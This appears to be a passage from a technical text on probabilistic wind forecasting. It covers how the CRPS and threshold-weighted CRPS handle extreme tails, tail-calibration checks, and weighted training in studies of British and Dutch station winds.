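With 100 cases, about a third of archives would give a stated probability of exceeding three standard deviations that is below 0.0006 or above 0.0027, when the true value is 0.00135. The relative error grows with distance from the mean because the normal tail falls so steeply. A 1% error in σ changes the exceedance probability by about 1.5% at one standard deviation, 10% at three and 17% at four. Averaged over many archives, rare events also occur more often than the forecasts state because of these errors, as the section on archive length showed.

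These errors barely change the mean CRPS. An error of 7.9% in σ raises the expected CRPS by about 0.15%, or 0.0017 m/s if σ is 2 m/s. A forecaster comparing the fitted model with the true one would need about 1,600 independent days of new data for the expected difference in score to reach twice its standard error.

The assumed shape is nevertheless very useful if it is right. With 1,000 cases, the fitted normal distribution gives the probability of exceeding three standard deviations with a relative standard error of about 25%. Counting exceedances would require about 12,000 cases for the same precision. If the shape is wrong, the estimate can be far off despite its apparent precision. For logistic errors with scale 1, minimum CRPS fitting of a normal distribution gives σ ≈ 1.70, as shown in an earlier section. The fitted model then gives a probability of 0.00135 for an error above 5.1, but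 the true value is 0.0061. A longer archive would reduce the sampling error but would not remove this bias.

Stormy days add to the uncertainty because their ensemble spread is often unusual. In an earlier example with 1,000 independent days, the coefficient linking forecast spread to ensemble spread had a standard error of 0.08. On a day with twice the typical ensemble spread, the predictive σ is then uncertain by about 6%, and the range for the three-standard-deviation event widens to 0.0007–0.0024. That is nearly as wide as the range for a constant σ with only 100 cases.

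### Letting the data choose the tail

A forecaster who doubts the normal tail can use a family with a shape parameter, such as the GEV distribution. Extreme value theory offers a second choice, the generalized Pareto distribution, for the amount x by which a value exceeds a high threshold. The probability of a larger excess than x is

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

which becomes e^(−x/σ) as ξ approaches 0. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail that falls like a power of x, and a negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit.

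Small changes in ξ have a large effect on the probability of winds far above the threshold. Suppose that the wind exceeds a threshold u on 1% of days, and that the scale σ of the excesses is 2 m/s. The table gives the chance that a wind above u also exceeds u + 8 m/s, and the average time between days when this happens.

| Shape ξ | Chance of going beyond u + 8 m/s | Average time between such days |
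|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.03% | 860 years |
| −0.1 | 0.6% | 45 years |
| 0 | 1.8% | 15 years |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 8 years |
| 0.2 | 5.3% | 5 years |

Eleven exceedances are too few to distinguish these cases. If the true ξ is 0 and the scale is unknown, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a large-sample variance of 1/n, where n is the number of independent exceedances. The sandwich formula gives a variance of 1.56/n for the minimum CRPS estimate, which is therefore 64% efficient, compared with 81% when estimating a normal standard deviation. With n = 11, the standard errors are roughly 0.30 for maximum likelihood and 0.38 for the CRPS, both larger than the gap between most rows of the table. One station would have to collect exceedances for about 170 years to reduce the CRPS estimate's standard error to 0.05.

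Fitting the shape parameter ξ to all days, as in a GEV-based EMOS model, uses many more cases. But the estimate then comes largely from ordinary weather, and the forecaster has to assume that one shape suits both the centre and the tail. The estimate may also remain unstable. In the rainfall model, Scheuerer restricted ξ to values between −0.278 and 1 so that the distribution kept a finite mean and a positive skew, but ξ still fluctuated more from day to day than the weight of the ensemble mean did.

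### Different tails with nearly equal scores

More data reduce these errors if the assumed distribution family is correct. If no family is assumed, a good expected CRPS guarantees nothing about the far tail, even with an unlimited archive. Two distributions are *tail equivalent* if they have the same upper endpoint and the ratio of their exceedance probabilities tends to a finite positive value as the threshold approaches that endpoint. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, prove that a forecast can come arbitrarily close to the best expected CRPS without being tail equivalent to the true distribution.

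Their construction takes the true distribution F and changes it only above a point u:

1. Keep every probability up to u, including the probability p of exceeding it.
2. Replace the excesses above u by draws from another distribution, which may have a much lighter tail than the original.
3. Compare the expected scores. The gap is at most 2p² times the mean excess above u under F.

The bound does not depend on the new tail, and it shrinks to zero as u rises. A weighted version of the bound holds for weighted forms of the CRPS.

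If p is 1% and the mean excess is 2 m/s, the bound is 0.0004 m/s. Suppose that the forecaster issues the same distribution every day and, as a limiting case, moves all the probability above u onto u itself. The forecast then gives stronger winds zero probability, so a single day with wind above u would refute it. If the true excesses are exponential, the change raises the expected CRPS by 0.0001 m/s, and a comparison of mean scores would need about 2,100 independent days to detect this increase at two standard errors.

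The CRPS can also leave open whether a tail is too light or too heavy. Taillardat and colleagues consider a Pareto truth with shape 0.1 and forecasts that multiply both its scale and its shape by a factor a. Such a forecast turns a true exceedance probability P into P^(1/a). According to their formula, a = 0.5 and a ≈ 1.6 have the same expected CRPS, 0.68, against 0.58 for the true distribution. For an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, the first forecast says 1 in 100 million and the second about 1 in 280. (They describe halving and doubling as indistinguishable, with scores around 0.7, but their formula gives 0.68 and 0.79.)

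Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extend the argument to every proper scoring rule with finite expected values. Let G be the truth and Q a distribution with a heavier tail. The forecast is a mixture that contains a small share λ of Q:

F_λ = (1 − λ)G + λQ.

However small λ is, F_λ has the tail of Q far enough out. With S(F, G) again as the expected penalty for issuing F when G is true, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

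S(F_λ, F_λ) = (1 − λ)S(F_λ, G) + λS(F_λ, Q).

Propriety gives two inequalities, S(F_λ, F_λ) ≤ S(G, F_λ) and S(Q, Q) ≤ S(F_λ, Q). Inserting both and rearranging leads to

S(F_λ, G) − S(G, G) ≤ (λ/(1 − λ)) [S(G, Q) − S(Q, Q)].

The right-hand side vanishes as λ goes to zero. For example, let G be an exponential distribution with mean 1 and Q a generalized Pareto distribution with scale 1 and ξ = 0.5. A 1% share of Q makes the forecast probability of exceeding 10 seven times too large but raises the expected CRPS by only about 0.001%.

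Asking for only the tail index, instead of a whole distribution, does not help, because no score is always lowest on average for the correct index. Suppose such a score existed. The mixture (1 − λ)G + λQ, where Q has the heavier tail, has G's index at λ = 0 and Q's index at every positive λ. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the expected score for reporting G's index minus that for reporting Q's would change linearly from negative to positive. The two reports would therefore tie at some λ between 0 and 1, where only Q's index is correct, which contradicts the assumption.

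*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scores together does not solve the problem either. If a collection of proper scores always separated the truth from heavier-tailed forecasts by some minimum amount, the largest penalty for a forecast with too light a tail would be infinite. Such a collection could only accept or reject a forecast's tail, not rank imperfect forecasts.

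### What a parametric family adds

Wessel and colleagues doubt that these results matter much in practice. They object that the construction sets no bound on u, so the tails may differ only at values nobody will ever observe. They also point out that forecasters often fit distributions to extremes successfully with proper scores such as the log score, and that the theory of M-estimation guarantees consistent estimates.

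The first objection is only partly convincing, because the mean CRPS can miss a difference between tails even at observable values. In the example above, u is the 99th percentile, which the wind exceeds 11 times in three years, yet the gap in mean CRPS is too small to detect with an archive of that length.

The second objection is stronger, because a parametric family usually excludes the mixtures and spliced tails that the proofs rely on. Within the family, changing ξ also changes the distribution at ordinary values, and so changes the expected score by a definite amount. With enough data, minimising the CRPS will therefore recover the right ξ, but only if the family is correct, including at values where the archive has no data.

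Many users also don't need the tail index. They may need only the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold, for example wind above 25 m/s, and the Brier score for that threshold is lowest on average for the true probability. Brehmer and Strokorb note that scores handle high quantiles better than tail indices. For such quantities, the obstacle is the number of cases. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also separates these problems, warning that similar expected scores need not mean similar tails, and that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with suitable scores.

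Wessel and colleagues tested how well a tail parameter can be estimated with the CRPS when the model family is correct. They drew 1,000 observations from a mixture of 40% normal and 60% generalized Pareto. The normal part had mean μ = 2 and standard deviation 1, and the Pareto part had scale 1 and shape ξ = 0.5. For each candidate pair of μ and ξ, they drew 250 values from the model and computed the mean CRPS against the 1,000 observations.

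When μ was known, the CRPS was lowest near the true ξ. When both parameters were unknown, minimising the CRPS determined μ precisely but could not identify ξ. The threshold-weighted CRPS showed the opposite pattern.

The experiment probably makes the task look harder than it is. By the sandwich formula, a fit with exact CRPS values would have standard errors of about 0.05 for ξ and 0.09 for μ. But ξ has little effect on the score, and moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected CRPS by only about 0.1%. Replacing the exact score with one from 250 random draws raises it by 0.4% on average, and the increase varies with the draws. This noise can easily hide the minimum, so a forecaster who wants to fit a shape parameter should use a closed-form CRPS or a very large sample.

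### Checking whether the tail is reliable

Mean scores give little information about the tail, so a forecaster has to check the tail directly. Allen and colleagues do this by asking separately whether exceedances of a high threshold t occur as often as forecast and whether they are as large as forecast.

The *occurrence ratio* is the number of observations above t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities 1 − Fᵢ(t) over all days. A ratio of 2 means that exceedances are twice as frequent as forecast.

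For the second question, the forecaster computes a *conditional PIT* value on every day with an observation y above t:

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

If the forecast distribution of the excesses is right, these values are uniform between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean the forecast tail is too light.

A forecast can pass either check and fail the other. If it gives every range of values above t half the correct probability, the conditional PIT values remain uniform but the occurrence ratio is 2. A forecast can also give the right exceedance probability on average but assign the wide distributions to the wrong days. Its occurrence ratio is then 1, but the largest observations fall far into the upper tails of forecasts that were too narrow.

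Allen and colleagues combine the checks by multiplying the occurrence ratio by the share of conditional PIT values no higher than v. For a reliable tail, the product is close to v for every v between 0 and 1. They call a forecast *probabilistically tail calibrated* if the product approaches v as the threshold t moves towards the upper end of the observations' range. The largest difference between the product and v, across all values of v, measures the miscalibration at a given threshold.

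An ordinary PIT histogram cannot replace these checks, because the "unfocused" forecaster from the first section has a flat histogram but is not tail calibrated. Tail calibration also does not measure skill, since a forecaster who issues the correct long-term distribution every day is tail calibrated too.

In a case study, Allen and colleagues fitted censored logistic and censored GEV models to one-day precipitation forecasts by minimising the CRPS. They trained on 20 years of twice-weekly reforecasts and tested on 81,548 forecasts for 112 central European stations in 2017 and 2018. The logistic model's CRPS was about 1% better than the GEV model's, so a forecaster choosing by CRPS would have picked the logistic model even though its tail was much too light.

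Allen and colleagues judged from their diagnostic plots that the GEV forecasts were tail calibrated, but formal tests were less clear. The table gives the tests' p-values, where a small value is evidence against calibration. The approximate numbers of exceedances follow from the percentiles.

| Threshold | Approximate percentile | Exceedances | p-value, size of excesses | p-value, occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
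| 5 mm | 97th | 2,400 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 10 mm | 99th | 800 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 15 mm | 99.5th | 400 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

The results of the two tests diverge as the threshold rises. The high p-value for the size of excesses at 15 mm may reflect a better fit further into the tail or the smaller number of cases. Both tests treat all pairs as independent, so the small p-values overstate the evidence against the model. Even with two years of data from 112 stations, some doubt about the tail remains.

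### What a short test period can reveal

At a single station, the uncertainty is far greater. Suppose the forecasts for three test years add up to 11 expected exceedances of the 99th percentile, and 11 occur. The occurrence ratio is 1, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.8 even if the days are independent. If the forecasts give only half the true probability, predicting 5.5 exceedances where 11 occur on average, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the error only about 54% of the time.

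The size of the excesses is even harder to check. With 11 conditional PIT values, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their distribution and a uniform one, rejects at the 5% level only if the gap exceeds a critical value of 0.39. If the excesses are exponential and the forecast makes them half their true size, the true gap is only 0.25, so the test will usually miss the error. The critical value falls to 0.25 only with about 30 independent exceedances, or eight years of data.

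Pooling stations adds more exceedances than new storms. Wessel and colleagues checked tail calibration at 124 British stations from January 2021 to March 2022, which covers one complete winter and most of another. Allen and colleagues give formulas for confidence intervals around the ratios and mention a bootstrap that resamples individual forecast-observation pairs, but both methods assume independence. Resampling all stations together in blocks of several days gives more realistic intervals, though with so few winters they may still be too narrow.

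A lower threshold also provides more cases. Three years at one station contain about 55 days above the 95th percentile, and if those days were independent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would usually detect a forecast that halved the excesses over the threshold. But a forecast that is reliable for the windiest 5% of days can still be badly wrong about the winds that cause damage.

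## Training on a score that stresses extremes

In an ordinary CRPS fit, moderate winds largely determine the coefficients, even if the forecasts are meant for storms. A forecaster can change this by giving strong winds more weight in the training score. The most obvious way to do this distorts the forecasts. A weighted version of the CRPS avoids this, but its benefits have been modest and depend on the amount of data.

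### Weighting by the observation

The obvious method multiplies each day's CRPS by a weight w(y) that grows with the observed wind y. Let g be the true density on a given day, and let C = ∫ w(y)g(y) dy. The expected weighted score of a forecast F is then

∫ w(y) CRPS(F, y) g(y) dy = C ∫ CRPS(F, y) h(y) dy, with h(y) = w(y)g(y)/C.

The right-hand side is a constant times the expected CRPS when the wind has density h. Since the CRPS is proper, the best forecast is h rather than g, so the weighted score is improper. If w increases with y, h overstates strong winds. If only days with winds above a threshold count, the best forecast gives winds above that threshold a probability of 100% every day.

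Wessel and colleagues tried this method on British wind forecasts, with a weight that other researchers had designed for single-valued rainfall forecasts:

w(y) = min(1, e^((y−a)/b)),

where a is the 90th percentile of the observed winds and b their standard deviation. The distortion is easy to calculate for a single day. Suppose that b is 4 m/s and the true distribution is normal, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s and a mean 6 m/s below a. The best forecast under the weighted score is then about 1 m/s too high, and it raises the probability of exceeding a from 0.135% to 0.53%.

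The experiment gave similar results. On test days with wind above the local 90th percentile, the model trained on the weighted score had a 26% better CRPS than the ordinary one. Over all days, however, its Brier score for wind exceeding that percentile was 18% worse, because it forecast strong wind far too often. Wessel and colleagues note that repeating stormy days in the training data has a similar effect.

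Judging forecasts only after disasters is the same mistake. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that it makes always predicting calamity a worthwhile strategy. They simulated observations from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean μ that itself varied with variance 1/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows μ, the "unconditional" one always issues a standard normal distribution, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The threshold of 1.64 is the 95th percentile.

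| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only observations above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

If only extreme observations are scored, the extremist forecaster can score better than the perfect forecaster. This problem is worst when predictability is low. When the predictable part, μ, explains most of the variation, the perfect forecaster scores better even on the extreme cases.

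Selecting or weighting days by the forecast causes no such problem, because the weight is fixed before the observation is known. For each forecast situation, the weight only multiplies the expected score by a constant, so the true distribution remains the best forecast. A forecaster may therefore give extra weight to days on which the ensemble predicted strong wind, but storms that the ensemble missed will receive little weight.

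### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS), which Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan introduced in 2011, leaves out part of the integral instead of weighting the days. For a threshold τ it is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt, integrated from τ upwards.

It adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds above τ and is proper for the same reason as the CRPS.

The twCRPS also equals the ordinary CRPS after censoring both the forecast and the observation at τ. Censoring moves all the forecast probability below τ onto τ and replaces any observation below τ with τ. The censored forecast's distribution function is 0 below τ and F from τ upwards. The censored observation's distribution function is also 0 below τ and unchanged from τ upwards, so censoring removes only the part of the CRPS integral below τ.

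For a normal forecast, let a = (τ − μ)/σ, and let v be the larger of a and the standardised error z. Then

twCRPS = σ [ v(2Φ(v) − 1) + 2φ(v) − aΦ(a)² − 2φ(a)Φ(a) − (1 − Φ(√2 a))/√π ].

Wessel and colleagues collected or derived such formulas for many distribution families, including the truncated normal, truncated logistic, gamma, log-normal and generalized Pareto. With these formulas, a program can fit an EMOS model by minimising the twCRPS in the same way as the CRPS.

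Calm days still affect the twCRPS. The forecast from the first section had a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s. With τ = 12 m/s, its twCRPS is 0.80 m/s for an observation of 13 m/s and 0.014 m/s for any observation up to 12 m/s. Doubling the standard deviation improves the first score to 0.60 m/s but worsens the second to 0.14 m/s. Exaggerating the chance of strong wind therefore worsens the score slightly on each of the many calm days.

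The twCRPS does not depend on how the forecast distributes probability below τ, so it is not strictly proper, and several sets of coefficients may fit equally well. A more serious problem arises if the training data contain no wind above τ. Every day's score is then the integral of (1 − F(t))² above τ, and the best fit gives strong wind as little probability as possible. Lerch and colleagues found the same effect when comparing forecasts. With 100 test cases and a high threshold, the twCRPS increasingly favoured a forecast with too light a tail over a better one. A three-year archive at one station may contain no example of the most damaging speeds, so τ has to be well below them.

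### Wind forecasts at 124 British stations

Weather researchers had used the twCRPS for years to evaluate forecasts, but Wessel and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic use for fitting postprocessing models. They used two-day forecasts of 10-metre wind at 124 stations from the UK Met Office's 18-member global ensemble. The training data covered the 21 months from April 2019 to December 2020, and the test data covered the following 15 months.

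They sorted the stations into four clusters by their observed winds and fitted truncated normal and truncated logistic models with eight coefficients to each cluster. Each cluster had 15 to 44 stations and roughly 10,000 to 28,000 training cases. The thresholds were the 80th and 90th percentiles of the local wind, which were only 4.1 and 5.7 m/s in the calmest inland cluster and 10.3 and 12.3 m/s on the most exposed coasts. Most of the study therefore concerns fairly windy days rather than damaging winds, which are much rarer.

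Training with the twCRPS improved the twCRPS on the test data by an average of about 0.8% with the threshold at the 80th percentile and 1.3% at the 90th. The largest gains in a single cluster were about 1.4% and 2.5%. Inland stations gained most and exposed coastal stations least. The ordinary CRPS worsened, by 3.64% with the truncated normal and 2.85% with the truncated logistic at the 90th percentile. Across clusters and thresholds, the more the twCRPS improved, the more the CRPS worsened, in a nearly linear relation. Wessel and colleagues call this a trade-off between the body and the tail of the distribution.

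A higher training threshold did not always give better forecasts of rarer winds. The next table shows the percentage improvement in the Brier score relative to CRPS training.

| Event: wind above the local | Normal, trained at 80th | Normal, trained at 90th | Logistic, trained at 80th | Logistic, trained at 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70th percentile | −0.62 | −3.34 | −0.43 | −2.71 |
| 80th percentile | −0.26 | −1.93 | −0.36 | −1.88 |
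| 90th percentile | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| 95th percentile | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.31 | −0.03 |

Models trained at the 80th percentile forecast both rarer events better than models trained at the 90th, and their forecasts of common winds worsened less. The differences are small, but they don't support setting the threshold as high as possible. Wessel and colleagues also trained models at the 60th and 95th percentiles. Each model did well around and slightly above its own threshold, but all did less well near the 99th percentile.

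Training on the twCRPS improved tail calibration more clearly than it improved the scores. Near the 90th percentile, models trained on the CRPS and the twCRPS had similar tail miscalibration, but at higher thresholds the twCRPS-trained models were much better calibrated. This held even on the exposed coasts, where the twCRPS itself hardly improved.

### Where the gain comes from

A calculation for the normal distribution suggests that these gains come from correcting a wrong model. Suppose that the wind has the same normal distribution every day, with unknown mean and standard deviation, and that τ is its 90th percentile. By the sandwich formula, a twCRPS fit needs about 15 times as many cases as a CRPS fit to estimate the standard deviation equally well, and about 22 times as many for the mean. Errors in the two estimates largely cancel above τ, so forecasts of the tail lose much less accuracy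 than these ratios suggest. Even so, the increase in expected twCRPS on new data due to estimation error is about 45% larger after a twCRPS fit than after a CRPS fit. When the model is correct, CRPS training therefore gives better forecasts of the tail as well.

The mixture experiment described in the previous section led Wessel and colleagues to suggest that the twCRPS can make estimation more efficient even if the model is correct. That may be true for a parameter that affects only the tail, but it is not true for the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution.

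The twCRPS can help if the model is wrong. In the earlier example with logistic errors, a normal distribution fitted by minimum CRPS gave a probability of 0.00135 to large errors whose true probability was 0.0061. With the mean held at its true value and τ at the 90th percentile, minimising the twCRPS raises the forecast probability to about 0.0022. This is still only about a third of the true probability, because a normal distribution's tail is too light for logistic errors whichever score is used to fit it.

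### How much data the weighted fit needs

The benefit of correcting a wrong model does not depend on the size of the archive, but the extra estimation error shrinks as the archive grows. The benefit should therefore outweigh the error once the archive is large enough, and the size required should be larger for higher thresholds because they leave fewer informative days.

Wessel and colleagues looked for it by varying the number of stations:

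1. Draw N stations at random from the 124, with replacement, ignoring the clusters.
2. Fit one truncated normal model to all of them by CRPS and another by twCRPS.
3. Compare the twCRPS of the two models on the test data for the same stations.
4. Repeat this 50 times for each N, for both thresholds, and for training on one year as well as the full 21 months.

The twCRPS improved consistently only when the training set included enough stations. It took more stations for the 90th percentile than for the 80th, and more with one year of data than with 21 months. Training on a single station brought little benefit. Each station has about 640 training days, of which about 64 exceed the 90th percentile.

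Some of the improvement as the number of stations N grows may come from a poorer starting point rather than from the extra data. A single model for a random mixture of inland and coastal stations is probably further from the truth than a model for one station, which leaves more for training on the twCRPS to correct. The comparison between one year and 21 months avoids this problem and also favours more data. However, the training data contain only one complete winter, so the spread of the 50 repetitions does not show how much the results would vary with other winters.

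Wessel and colleagues offer two explanations for the need for data: tail properties are hard to infer from few cases, and the twCRPS may have little power to distinguish between candidate models. They support the second explanation by citing Lerch and colleagues, who tested how often different scores identify the better of two forecasts. Weighted scores had no consistent advantage, even in simulations designed to favour them. A theorem by Neyman and Pearson explains this result when one of the two forecasts is the true distribution. The most powerful test then compares the likelihoods of all the data, which is almost the same as comparing unweighted log scores.

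Tail calibration generally improved even with few stations or just one, although Wessel and colleagues give no figures for this. Tail calibration can improve without the twCRPS improving, because the twCRPS also depends on how well the forecasts separate windy days from calm ones. A noisier fit may get the average frequency and size of exceedances right but assign them less accurately to individual days. The improvement in calibration could still be worthwhile for a user who needs reliable warning probabilities, but one station's record is too short to confirm the improvement there.

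### Two compromises

A forecaster who cares about all winds can train on the sum

CRPS + γ twCRPS,

which is the same as giving thresholds above τ a weight of 1 + γ and all others a weight of 1. The sum is strictly proper, and the CRPS part keeps the fit reasonable when few or no observations exceed τ. For a normal distribution with τ at its 90th percentile, thresholds above τ contribute only 8% of the expected CRPS. With γ = 20, they contribute 64% of the sum.

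In the British data, γ = 20 with the 90th percentile reduced the loss in CRPS from 3.64% to 1.58% for the truncated normal, which kept nearly all of its gain in twCRPS. For the truncated logistic, the loss fell from 2.85% to 1.75%. On the exposed coasts, training on the sum gave a better twCRPS than training on the twCRPS alone. That cluster had only 15 stations, so the CRPS term may have helped by steadying the coefficients.

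The second compromise fits the model twice and averages the two predictive distribution functions:

F = λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₂,

where F₁ comes from CRPS training and F₂ from twCRPS training. This is called a linear pool. Its CRPS is

λ CRPS(F₁, y) + (1 − λ) CRPS(F₂, y) − λ(1 − λ) ∫ (F₁(t) − F₂(t))² dt,

so it always scores at least as well as the weighted average of its two components. The same holds for the twCRPS. With λ = 0.6, the loss in CRPS for the truncated normal can therefore be at most 40% of 3.64%, or about 1.5%, and the pool must keep at least 40% of the gain in twCRPS. In the experiment it did better than that and kept most of the gain.

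Both compromises can reach a similar balance. Changing γ requires a new fit, whereas a forecaster can change λ at any time. But averaging distributions in the pool widens the forecast, which is harmful if the components are already wide enough. Wessel and colleagues tried letting λ depend on how far the ensemble mean was from the threshold, but this did not substantially improve on a fixed value.

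### Tuned weights for Dutch winds

Hakvoort and colleagues replaced the abrupt threshold with a smooth weight inside the integral:

w(t) = c + Φ((t − m)/s).

The weight rises from c for light winds to c + 1 for strong ones, with m setting the position of the rise and s its width. The forecasts were two-day winter forecasts from a single high-resolution run, and the observations came from 47 Dutch stations, excluding three with many missing values. The training data had 23,513 cases in three parts, each covering about one winter's worth of months. The 99th percentile of the wind was 16.3 m/s in the first part, 13.3 in the second and 15.4 in the third, so a threshold estimated from one winter could easily be off by 2 or 3 m/s.

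Hakvoort and colleagues used an automatic search to tune linear EMOS models and convolutional neural networks, which can use the pattern of forecast winds around a station. The search tried about 200 settings, fitting on two parts of the data and testing on the third, in turn. It looked for settings that gave both a good CRPS and a good twCRPS above 12 m/s, roughly the 95th percentile. These two goals conflicted, so the search produced a range of compromises instead of one best setting.

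For linear models, the trade-off was strong. With an abrupt threshold at 12 m/s, the Brier score improved by up to about 20% for winds above 15 m/s but worsened by about 50% for some moderate winds. Smooth weights reduced both the gain and the loss. The results above 15 m/s were very uncertain because the test data contained few such winds.

The best network was about 5% better for strong winds with tuned weights than with the ordinary CRPS, and it was not noticeably worse below 12 m/s. Hakvoort and colleagues call the absence of a trade-off surprising. One reason may be that the tuned weights were mild. By the formula, a threshold of 20 m/s counted only 1.6 times as much as one at 0 m/s. In the sharpest weighting they selected for linear models, 12 m/s counted about 50 times as much as 5 m/s. When they trained the network with those weights, it became worse at almost all wind speeds. The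 network's mild weighting hardly changed the linear model. A flexible network may also require less compromise, because it can fit the centre and the tail at the same time.

Changing the model helped more than changing the score. The networks' Brier scores were 10–15% better than the linear model's, about two to three times the gain from tuned weights. Above 17 m/s, however, the linear model with the abrupt threshold was best. The choice of distribution (truncated normal, log-normal or GEV) made no significant difference.

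Wessel and colleagues found that estimating the weighted score from random draws was slow and much less robust than using formulas. Hakvoort and colleagues had no difficulty with 250 draws per case for linear models, and when they checked this with the ordinary CRPS, draws and the exact formula gave almost identical models. The optimisation method probably explains the difference. Wessel and colleagues used BFGS, which is sensitive to noise in the score, while Hakvoort and colleagues used stochastic gradient methods, which are designed for noisy gradients.

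### Penalising a miscalibrated tail

Since a good twCRPS does not guarantee a calibrated tail, a forecaster can also put tail calibration directly into the training score. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, did this for three-day forecasts at the same British stations. Their threshold was 12.5 m/s everywhere, about the 97.5th percentile of all the winds. The penalty sorts the conditional PIT values of the m training cases above the threshold, multiplies each by the occurrence ratio O, and averages the distances

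|O z₍ᵢ₎ − i/m|.

It is close to zero if exceedances are as frequent and as large as forecast. The table shows how three additions to the CRPS, each multiplied by 5, changed the results of a truncated normal EMOS model on the test data. Positive percentages are improvements.

| Added to the CRPS | CRPS | twCRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twCRPS | −0.09% | +0.12% | −14% | +45% |
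| Penalty on overall miscalibration | −0.28% | −1.04% | +17% | −10% |
| Penalty on tail miscalibration | −4.77% | −1.16% | −187% | +65% |

Adding the twCRPS looks like the best option, because it removed almost half of the tail miscalibration while barely worsening the CRPS. The direct penalty removed more but worsened both the CRPS and the twCRPS, which measures accuracy above the threshold. Penalising only the size of the exceedances, and not their frequency, was worse still. It made the conditional PIT values more uniform but severely degraded everything else, much as judging forecasts only on extreme days does.

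In this second study, Wessel and colleagues also tried neural networks and generative models, which produce random draws instead of a formula for the distribution. None of the three types of model had a calibrated tail after ordinary CRPS training, so using a more flexible model was not enough to calibrate it. With a large archive, the penalties do not shift the fit of a correct model, because they vanish at the true distribution. With a short archive, they depend on very few values. Three years at one station contain about 27 days above the 97.5th percentile, and a penalty computed from those days could easily make the model fit the chance details of a few storms.

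Waghmare and Ziegel observe that weighted scores are still more common in evaluation than in training. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses the twCRPS to compare a machine-learning weather model with a high-resolution physical one. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) removes possible biases from single-valued forecasts before applying a threshold-weighted score. The resulting score measures how much information the forecasts contain about extremes, but a forecaster with a short archive still has to turn that information into calibrated probabilities.
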